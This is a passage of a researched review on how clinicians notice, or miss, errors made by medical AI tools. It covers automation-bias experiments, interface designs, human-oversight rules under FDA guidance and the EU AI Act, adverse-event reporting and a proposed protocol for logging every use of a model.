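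A plausible error is harder to catch. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether CORA's citations supported its answer, even if they disagreed with it. When CORA was wrong and the physician had first been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought no citation supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Citations also helped physicians accept correct advice, so removing them would have a drawback. However, the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, and physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support for CORA's. Fluent writing could have a similar effect, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct test of this.

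Whether clinicians answer before or after seeing the AI's answer could also matter. A clinician who commits to an answer first has something to compare the AI's with, although the physicians in the CORA study did this and still abandoned 17 right answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and others that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but that result does not show in which order clinicians catch more of the AI's errors.

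There is less evidence about workload. The registration of Qazi and colleagues' trial, reproduced by MedPath, lists time pressure and fatigue among the things that can worsen automation bias, but the trial did not vary them. Its physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, more than many doctors have in a busy clinic. AI can also add to the workload. In the Nottingham study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

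### From planted errors to practice

Researchers include many errors in these experiments because they need enough of them to measure. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms after the training set. Half of the AI predictions that Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians came from biased models, and half of the cases in the flawed arm of the Pakistani trial contained errors.

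How often a system is wrong depends on its output. At Michigan, about 87% of the encounters that the second Epic sepsis model flagged did not involve sepsis, so staff would soon learn to doubt an alert. But only about 2% of the encounters it did not flag involved sepsis. Staff who came to trust the absence of an alert would usually be right, so they would get little practice at noticing missed cases.

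Rare errors could therefore be harder to catch than the planted ones, because clinicians have less reason to be suspicious. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may also unconsciously shift their threshold for suspicion when a reading list contains more cancers than usual. Other differences could make the laboratory results too pessimistic. A doctor in a clinic can question and examine a real patient, whom a mistake could harm, and may have learned a tool's weaknesses over months of use. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that Dratsch and colleagues measured reactions to a simulated system, not to a product in use.

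The results were more reassuring in a trial where the model was wrong less often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without a model called PulmoFoundation. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Only 12 readings, one for every ten wrong outputs, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong output. In the CORA study, physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, or nearly one in five.

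The two studies differed in task, model and clinicians, so they don't prove that rare errors are easier to catch. The pathologists may also have been wrong without the model in some of the 120 cases. In those cases the model did no additional harm, but nobody caught its error.

The experiments show that wrong outputs can cause clinicians to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. They cannot show how many such mistakes would occur in a hospital, because that depends on how often the system is wrong and how often clinicians follow its wrong outputs. If clinicians followed half of all wrong outputs, a system that was wrong in 30% of cases would mislead them 150 times in 1,000 cases, while one that was wrong in 2% would mislead them 10 times. A hospital would also have to measure the share of wrong outputs that its own staff followed. With an error rate of 2%, it would need about 5,000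 cases to observe 100 errors, and a reliable answer for every case to identify them.

### When AI influences the reference answers

Reliable diagnoses to check an AI system against are harder to find once a hospital uses the system, because clinicians' diagnoses may already reflect its output. Suppose a hospital checks a mammography system against its radiologists' diagnoses. The system detects 80 of 100 cancers, and the radiologists confirm all 80. They find 71% of the other 20 when unaided and 39% with AI, the rates in the Nottingham study.

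| Source of the reference answers | Cancers recorded | Cancers the system detected | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Radiologists unaided | 94 | 80 | 85% |
| Radiologists with AI | 88 | 80 | 91% |

The system looks better in the last row only because the radiologists missed more of the cancers that it missed, so the more they rely on it, the better it appears to perform. A hospital can reduce this problem by comparing the system's output with diagnoses from clinicians who have not seen it, or by waiting to see which patients later develop symptoms of cancer.

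Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much the choice of reference answers can matter. They had 51 Hungarian high-school students label 50 knee X-rays as showing osteoarthritis or not, once with a classifier and once without, 28 days apart. The X-rays came from a public collection whose labels the researchers had used to train the classifier. They selected the 50 images so that the classifier agreed with the collection's label on 35 of them.

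AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when answers were scored against the collection's labels. The researchers then asked a radiologist and two radiologists in training to grade the X-rays independently. These graders found 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to classify. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with AI, but the increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

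Most of the original improvement came from the 23 ambiguous images. On those, seeing the classifier's output changed 116 of the students' answers to match the collection's labels and 26 to differ from them. These labels were disputed, but the scoring counted the shift towards them as greater accuracy. Apparent over-reliance also fell, from 15.6% of AI-assisted decisions on all 50 images to 7.8% on the other 27, partly because the ambiguous images were excluded.

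The three graders often disagreed before their discussion, so the study cannot show which set of labels is closer to the truth. It also did not use the students' labels in a later test. If someone had used them as a new reference standard, some would have reflected the classifier's output, and a similar classifier would probably have scored too well against them. Clinicians might be harder to influence than students with no medical training, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that they can be influenced too.

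### Loss of skill

Clinicians can catch only the errors they still have the skill and attention to recognise. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a decline in skill among 19 doctors in Poland who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

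Four centres introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021 as part of a trial and switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the detector arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

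The main objection is that the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI during those months. They also had no comparison group of centres that never adopted it, so anything else that changed over the winter could have contributed to the drop in detection. The later patients were slightly younger (a median of 59 instead of 62), which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had a colonoscopy. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after, so there is no sign that they missed more of the most dangerous growths, though the numbers are too small to rule it out.

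If AI did cause the drop, a change in attention seems a more likely explanation than a loss of skill, because the doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience and three months is a short time to lose the ability to find polyps. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors reallocate effort when a tool reliably takes over part of a task. Doctors might spend less time searching each frame for polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe if hospitals do not preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less over the bowel wall when AI was on. They worry that trainees may never learn to search thoroughly.

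By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and others, interprets that study's results as a sign that doctors learn from working with AI. In a reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their own study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

They also raised a problem with existing trials, which often compare colonoscopies with and without AI. If using AI makes doctors less thorough when they work without it, the unaided group will do worse than it would have before AI arrived, and the benefit of AI will look too large. In 20 randomised trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. A six-point drop in unaided performance would account for most of that increase, but nobody has shown that such a drop occurred in those trials.

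## Designing a system so that its errors can be noticed

Clinicians miss many of an AI system's errors, but how many they miss depends partly on what the software shows them and when. There is still little evidence on which designs help. UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* describes a framework by Joann Elmore, Tad Brunyé and Stephen Mitroff. The framework leaves open basic questions such as what form AI output should take and whether doctors should see it immediately, after their own review or only on request.

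### One X-ray, two interfaces

In a hypothetical case, a 24-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain. His X-ray shows a thin rim of air above the left lung, a sign that the lung has partly collapsed. The AI system has learned the shortcut that Zech and colleagues warned about, and recognises collapsed lungs by the chest tubes used to treat them. This patient has no tube yet, so the system reports the X-ray as normal. A radiologist could review that result through either of two interfaces.

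| Step | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | "AI: normal" appears beside the patient's name | The X-ray opens at full size with the referring doctor's note and no AI result |
| First task | Read a draft report that already rules out a collapsed lung | Mark any findings on the image |
| AI output | The word "normal" | A list of the conditions checked, with a note that the system detects 90% of collapsed lungs in patients with a chest tube and 50% in patients without one |
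| Signing the report | One click | If the radiologist and the system disagree, an enlarged view of the area and a request for a final decision |

With Interface A, the radiologist could open the X-ray and find the collapse, but nothing on the screen prompts her to. With Interface B, she searches the whole image before she sees any result that might reassure her. If she still misses the collapse, the 50% figure is a reason to look again, because this patient has typical symptoms and no tube.

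Interface B has its note only because someone tested the system separately on patients without a tube. Otherwise the interface would have shown one overall figure, perhaps 85%, which might have wrongly reassured the clinician. Her own first reading can help her notice an error even if nobody has anticipated the weakness. It is therefore more useful than the note against undiscovered errors, which are the reason for involving a clinician.

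### An experiment on forced thinking

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several such designs. Because clinicians are hard to recruit, the study tested 199 lay people online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong because it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

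Two designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain. Three other designs used "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they think for themselves. In one, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

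| Design | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately did about as well as random guessing, which would have scored about 10%. Cognitive forcing recovered less than half of what they had lost. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show which is best.

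Forcing may also have lowered participants' scores slightly when the AI was right. It helped considerably on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, yet the total score barely changed, which implies that participants scored about 67% instead of 72% on the rest. That difference may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing is much less useful with an accurate system. In 1,000 cases with an error rate of 2%, the same percentages would mean about four more right answers on the 20 wrong outputs and about 49 fewer on the 980 correct ones. A hospital with such a system might do better to reserve forcing for decisions where a missed error would be most dangerous.

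Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that asked its staff which interface they preferred could end up with the one that makes errors hardest to notice. Buçinca and colleagues checked whether forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, these people improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong, while others improved from 3% to 6%. But both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the right ingredient to remove.

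These participants lacked clinicians' expertise and responsibilities, so the percentages are a poor guide to how large the effects would be in a hospital.

### Recording a judgement first

If clinicians must record their own judgement before seeing the AI's output, the AI becomes a second opinion. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after deciding for themselves. This protects clinicians only partly, since the physicians in the CORA study answered first and still abandoned some correct answers.

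The main drawback of making clinicians enter their own reading before they see the system's output is the time it takes. Every case still gets a full human reading, so a hospital that bought the system to save reading time will save little. Busy clinicians may also enter "normal" without looking, just to reveal the output. Showing the output only on request takes less time, but a clinician who is confident in a wrong reading has no reason to ask for it.

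### Showing the source evidence

Showing the evidence beside each claim gives the clinician something specific to check. For example, if a language model's advice relies on the patient having good kidney function, the software can display the laboratory result and its date. In the CORA study, physicians who had answered correctly nearly always kept their answer when they judged that no citation supported the AI's wrong one.

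Evidence is easiest to check when the output is short. In *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, Satheakeerthy, Jesudason and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3, which newer models have since replaced, to complete the plans in 20 eye clinic notes. They judged six of the suggestions unsafe. In one, the doctor had planned surgery to remove a tube, but the model suggested a return visit in six months. In another, the doctor wanted a pressure check within a week, but the model suggested a review in three months.

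A doctor who had just examined the patient could probably correct either suggestion at once. Satheakeerthy and colleagues worry more about tools that return a complete note, because clinicians may struggle to find an error in a large block of text. Their pilot did not test this. They take their approach from programming assistants, which people can use safely when errors are easy to detect and contain. Errors are harder to detect in medicine, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but a doctor may not learn for months that a follow-up visit was too late.

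Clinicians cannot tell from citations what an answer leaves out, such as the malaria missing from the Kenyan child's list of diagnoses. The interface can at least show them which inputs the system did not receive, such as an image that failed to upload.

### Uncertainty, explanations and heat maps

An uncertainty estimate directs the clinician's attention to doubtful cases and takes little time to read. However, it can make the other cases seem safer than they are. In the earlier example of an abstention rule, 30 of the model's 80 errors were among its more certain cases. Those cases would carry no warning, so clinicians might check them less carefully. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, adding the AI's confidence to its explanation made no significant difference.

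People often miss an AI's error even when its explanation contains the evidence. The explanations in that experiment listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so when the AI was wrong, the main source of carbohydrates was missing from the list. Participants could have caught the error by comparing the list with the photograph, but few did. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is competent. Participants did better with the forcing designs, which used the same explanations, so an explanation may be more useful when something prompts people to check it.

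Heat maps show which parts of an image influenced the output, but not whether the model interpreted those parts correctly. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, they did not clearly protect clinicians from biased predictions. A heat map is even less useful when the model misses a finding. For the man with the collapsed lung, it might highlight both lungs evenly, which would look like a thorough search.

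### Pauses and limits on caseload

A forced pause gives people time to form their own view before the output appears, but 30 seconds on each of 100 X-rays adds up to 50 minutes. In the meal experiment, participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image. A radiologist who saw that message a hundred times a day would probably start another task instead of studying the X-ray. Prompts can also become less effective with repetition. *From model failure to system harm*, which proposes a series of safety checks for hospitals, cites studies in which repeated notifications changed how users responded to them. Pausing only when the clinician and the system disagree would cause fewer interruptions, but it would not help when they agree on a wrong answer.

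The evidence for limiting the number of cases per reviewer is indirect, but simple arithmetic supports a limit. Suppose a radiologist needs 40 seconds to approve an AI result and two minutes to check it properly. In a four-hour session she could approve 360 results or check 120. If the hospital gives her 240, she cannot check them all properly, whatever the interface looks like. A limit of 120 would make the shortage of reviewing time visible, but the other 120 patients would need another reviewer or have to wait. *From model failure to system harm* recommends that hospitals model these effects before introducing a system and decide in advance how to respond to delays, for example by adding staff or changing the alert threshold.

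In *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations*, a position statement for the US Society of General Internal Medicine, Crowe, Shah and colleagues (2024) doubt that physicians will recognise a tool's failures or agree to become "AI supervisors". They want developers to build tools that doctors can trust as pilots trust GPS. That would be better than having doctors supervise AI, but models that lose accuracy at new hospitals don't warrant such trust. Crowe and colleagues also ask for "obvious and intuitive mechanisms for verification", so they still expect doctors to do some checking.

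### Four conditions for effective oversight

An interface can help a clinician notice an error, but the clinician must also be able to act on it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who argue that meaningful oversight requires more than a clinician's involvement and give four conditions for it. The table applies these conditions to the man with the collapsed lung.

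| Condition | What the radiologist needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | To know that it often misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest tube | The hospital received only an overall accuracy figure |
| Time to assess its output | Long enough to examine the X-ray | She has 240 results to approve in one session |
| Authority to challenge it | The right to overrule the result without a penalty | Managers criticise staff who often disagree with the system |
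| Practical ability to intervene | A way to stop the patient from going home | The result has already triggered his discharge |

If any one condition fails, the other three can be useless. A radiologist who finds the collapse after the man has left can do little for him, despite her expertise and authority, unless someone can call him back. Software design mainly affects knowledge and the ability to intervene, while time and authority depend largely on how the hospital organises the work. Van de Sande and his co-authors therefore want hospitals to plan for the conditions from the purchase of a system to its retirement, so that safety does not depend on individuals staying vigilant.

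In practice, some of these conditions can also be met without the others. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which used newborn discharge as its test case, found that staff could be responsible for a document without having the means to verify it. Staff who recognised and reported a concern did not necessarily control the final decision.

The four conditions come from an argument rather than an experiment, and meeting them may not be enough. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had training, time and the freedom to reject the advice, but those who received flawed recommendations still scored lower. But their course taught them about AI in general, so they may not have known how this particular system failed. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that any safeguard should be judged by whether it works in the conditions where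 it has to protect the patient.

### The US exemption for software that professionals can check

American law makes a clinician's ability to check software part of the test for whether the FDA regulates it. Some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. In short, exempt software must:

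1. not analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as an ECG trace;
2. work from medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines;
3. support a health professional's decision instead of replacing or directing it;
4. enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, the required inputs, and how they built and tested the algorithm. They should also identify any patient groups in which its performance is untested or highly variable, and the output should flag missing or corrupted data. These recommendations resemble the note in Interface B. But software that reads X-rays always fails the first criterion, so neither interface could qualify, however easy its output was to check.

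Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. For example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke may be exempt from device rules, but software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours is not. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the 6 January version, explains that the 2022 guidance had put this limit on urgent decisions under the third criterion. Moving it changed little in practice, and the FDA still has not defined when a decision is time-critical.

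The guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. Such software fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This could be risky if the software is wrong about there being only one option, because a clinician who sees a single diagnosis has to think of alternatives unprompted.

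The larger weakness is that software can meet the fourth criterion by enabling clinicians to review the basis for its recommendations, whether or not they do. Participants in the meal experiment could also have reviewed the basis for each suggestion, but they mostly failed to notice when a suggestion was wrong. The FDA says developers may need usability testing, but it does not require them to show that professionals catch a given share of errors. For exempt software, the professional's review replaces the FDA's, so missed errors matter more than they would for a product the agency had examined.

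### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU requires human oversight of high-risk AI rather than treating it as a route to exemption. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The article's text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires that overseers be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance, and remain aware of automation bias. These abilities must be "appropriate and proportionate", so how much a developer must do is open to argument.

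*EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, explains that Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to ensure that its overseers have competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover much of what van de Sande's conditions cover, but they do not mention time, although "support" could include it. The FDA guidance addresses time directly but not the clinician's authority within the hospital.

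*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies these duties to software that reads prostate scans. Uncertain cases would go to a radiologist, and users could override the software. A user who noticed a poor image or an output that did not fit the scan would pass the case on and record the reason. Existing EU medical device law calls for safety mechanisms that could imply an override, but it does not specifically require human oversight, so Article 14 would add that requirement.

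The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI do not apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several deadlines because technical standards and national arrangements were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for high-risk AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028. Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, says the previous date was 2 August 2027. It adds that systems already on the market by the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore be using an older X-ray system without the required safeguards well after 2028.

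The duties may also change. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit requirements of the AI Act where device law already gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports a separate Commission proposal, from December 2025, to make device law the main framework for medical AI. If that happens, the force of the oversight duty will depend on whether legislators carry it over into device law.

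*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional methods cannot easily test whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that an override button exists and that staff have heard of automation bias. But Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching did, so awareness of the bias alone may offer little protection against it.

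A more direct test is to show clinicians known errors through the real interface and count how many they catch. *From model failure to system harm* recommends testing how clinicians respond when the advice is incorrect and when a recommendation is deliberately withheld, which would cover errors of commission and omission. If clinicians caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. Clinicians who knew about the test would probably look harder than usual, so the rate in everyday work could be lower.

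## Reporting errors and acting on the reports

When a clinician catches an AI system's error, her current patient benefits, but later patients benefit only if someone corrects the system, warns its other users or switches it off. That requires the clinician to record and report what happened, and someone to investigate the report.

### From one caught error to a corrected system

Suppose the radiologist in the earlier example spots the young man's collapsed lung even though the system labelled his X-ray normal. The experiments on automation bias suggest that many clinicians would miss the error and so could not report it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) adds that clinicians may check an output less closely when it agrees with what they already suspect.

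The radiologist then needs to save the X-ray, the output and the software version. Without the version, an investigator may test a copy that the developer has since updated and find nothing wrong. If the tool is a language model, she also needs to save the exact wording of its answer, since the same question may produce a different answer next time.

A clinician who has corrected an error may easily leave it unreported, because the patient is already getting treatment and the form would take several minutes of a busy shift. Other problems don't even look like errors, so people are unlikely to report them as malfunctions. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the hypothetical example of doctors who ignore a triage tool they find unhelpful.

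Investigators have to work out whether the error was a one-off or part of a pattern. Here they would need to compare the system's results for collapsed lungs with and without chest tubes, which they cannot do from one report. Even basic facts may be unavailable. Babic and colleagues describe a report on a glucose meter that the manufacturer could not investigate because the user declined to help.

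Finally, someone with authority has to act on the report. A hospital can change an alert threshold or switch a system off, but usually only the developer can retrain the model. If the hospital acts alone, other hospitals with the same system may never hear about the fault.

### Clinicians as detectors of distribution shift

In April 2020, Epic's sepsis model began raising spurious alerts at the University of Michigan's hospital. The pandemic had changed the patient population and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital's AI committee switched the model off. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) use this case in their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* to argue that clinicians can help detect distribution shift by noticing when a model's predictions stop matching their own judgement. The committee's chair co-wrote the letter.

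“The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence” divides the work between clinicians and a committee that oversees the hospital's AI. The examples in the table come from this letter and its supplement.

| Change | Example | What clinicians can flag | What the committee can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New record software | A model predicting deaths in intensive care got worse after a switch of software | A model that behaves differently after an update | Compare inputs and outputs before and after |
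| New setting | The AUC of an arthritis model fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public one | Outputs that make less sense in the new clinic | Run the model silently first |
| New treatment | Wider use of statins made predictions of heart disease inaccurate | Risks that seem consistently too high or too low | Monitor calibration |
| New habits | Ink marks on the skin changed a melanoma classifier's specificity by up to 40% | Small changes in how staff work | Ask departments about planned changes |

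Finlayson and colleagues also want reporting to be easy, and they want the committee to tell clinicians that it has noted their concern and what it has done about it. Staff who never hear back have little reason to report again.

Clinicians are better placed to notice abrupt or bizarre failures than gradual ones. The pandemic was an unusually easy shift to notice because it was sudden and everyone knew about it. EuroSCORE's predictions of surgical deaths, by contrast, drifted over ten years, and a surgeon who saw only a few deaths a year would have had little chance of noticing.

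### Where the reports go

A hospital's own incident system is usually the most immediate place to report an AI error. Staff already use it for falls and medication errors, and the hospital can act on a report the same day. However, a form designed for falls may have no field for a software version, and the report may stay within the hospital and never reach the wider reporting systems that regulators run.

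| Channel | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's MAUDE database | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events; clinicians and patients may | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again |
| UK Yellow Card scheme | Clinicians and patients may; manufacturers have a separate legal duty | Suspected problems with medicines and medical devices, including software |
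| EU medical device law | Manufacturers must | Serious incidents |
| EU AI Act | Developers of high-risk AI must, once the rules apply | Serious incidents, but for medical devices only breaches of fundamental rights |

In the United States, manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, or five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. The radiologist's hospital would have no duty to report the missed collapse, because she caught it before it did any harm. These duties cover only medical devices, so nobody has to tell the FDA about errors in decision-support software that US law exempts from device regulation.

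The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the Yellow Card scheme, which lets British doctors report a suspected fault without proving that the software caused it. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have also had to monitor their devices under stricter rules and report serious incidents within 15 days.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Hospitals must monitor the systems they use and tell the developer about serious incidents. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination, because device law already requires manufacturers to report injuries. These duties, like the oversight duty in Article 14, depend on the postponed rules for high-risk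 AI.

### What the FDA's reports contain

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). One identifies microbes from laboratory cultures, and the other is a glucose meter that works with a phone app. Their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, or more people may use them, so the counts don't show that they are less safe than other products.

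Much of the information that an investigator would want was missing, more often than in reports on medical devices generally.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The counts that Babic and colleagues give for the second row work out to 65%, not 73%.) The missing locations matter most for distribution shift, because nobody can tell from these reports whether a product fails more often in one kind of hospital.

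The categories can mislead too. Both deaths in the database were of users of the glucose meter, but nothing in the reports suggested that the meter was responsible. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The report classified this as an injury, but the company traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software.

It is often impossible to tell what part the AI played in an event. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports on AI devices. Only 108 were potentially related to the AI, and 148 had too little information to tell. Standard problem codes don't resolve this, because the software problem category used in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* covers both AI and ordinary programs.

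An earlier analysis of 266 reports from 2015 to 2021, which Babic and colleagues cite, found that problems with input data contributed to 218 events (82%). This is weak evidence of noise sensitivity, since in 203 of those events the device captured no data, mostly because of mechanical faults. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Only 15 events involved flawed data, such as scans with missing portions, and 25 involved errors in the algorithm's processing.

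The same analysis found that mistakes in how people used a device were rarer than faults in the device but more likely to cause harm (10 of 18 events, compared with 33 of 248). Five people who were having heart attacks received a reading of "normal sinus rhythm" from a home ECG device. The readings may have been correct, because the device checks the heart's rhythm and cannot detect a heart attack, but at least one person delayed seeking care because of them.

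Some of the most important errors do not qualify for a report. Babic and colleagues imagine a model that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The model is badly calibrated, but no single prediction counts as a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% risk can still be healthy. They propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in training data and conditions of use, along with checks for unequal performance between groups.

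### Why reports cannot give an error rate

Suppose clinicians use a system 50,000 times and it makes 1,000 errors. They notice half of the errors and report 5% of those, so 25 reports arrive. Here is that system (A) beside two others:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 50,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Errors | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Errors noticed | 500 | 500 | 100 |
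| Share of noticed errors reported | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Reports | 25 | 25 | 50 |

A's error rate is ten times B's and five times C's, but a regulator who saw only the last row would think that A and B were equally safe and that C was the worst. The FDA's database does not contain the number of uses, so nobody can calculate a rate from it for any device. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of a procedure that does not involve AI, gives the same warning.

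If the regulator knew the number of uses, it could distinguish A from B, but it still couldn't calculate an error rate. System A would have one report per 2,000 uses, while its true rate is one error per 50. To calculate the true rate from the reports, the regulator would also need to know what share of errors clinicians notice and report.

Reports can still reveal that a type of failure exists. One clear account of a model missing a collapsed lung in a patient without a chest tube could be enough to prompt a proper test. Drug regulators work in a similar way. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* points out that doctors widely prescribe some drugs whose mechanisms are poorly understood, and argues that monitoring after approval can help make opaque algorithms safer too.

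### A record of every use

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes that software should record every use of a medical AI model, whether or not anyone suspects an error. The protocol, MedLog, is modelled on the activity logs that computer systems keep. The paper's authors come from hospitals, universities and companies, including Epic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Each record has nine fields, shown here with invented entries for the man with the collapsed lung.

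| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time, server, event number and MedLog version | 02:14, event 58213 |
| Model instance | The model and its version, with links to its documentation | Chest X-ray model, version 3.2 |
| User identity | The person or program that called the model | The X-ray archive, for the emergency department |
| Target identity | The patient or other subject of the output | The man's record number |
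| Inputs | The data, or a link to it if the files are large | A link to his X-ray |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Intermediate steps, retrieved documents or uncertainty estimates | Score for collapsed lung: 0.08 |
| Outputs | What people saw | "Normal" |
| Outcomes | Later actions and results, where available | Radiologist found a collapse; chest tube inserted |
| User feedback | Ratings or comments | "Missed collapse, no tube present" |

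The software creates the record when the model starts to run, so a record exists even if the model crashes. It adds outcomes and feedback later. The radiologist would no longer have to save the evidence herself, and an investigator could search for every patient whom version 3.2 classified as normal and who later received a chest tube. The log also counts uses, so it provides the denominator for error rates that the FDA's database lacks.

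Logs contain sensitive information about patients and staff, and detailed ones could help an attacker copy the model. They can also take up a lot of storage, so Noori and colleagues suggest keeping full details only for a sample of cases, or after an update. A clinic with little infrastructure could start by logging only the header, model and outputs. That would show how often the system ran and what it reported, but not whether the outputs were correct.

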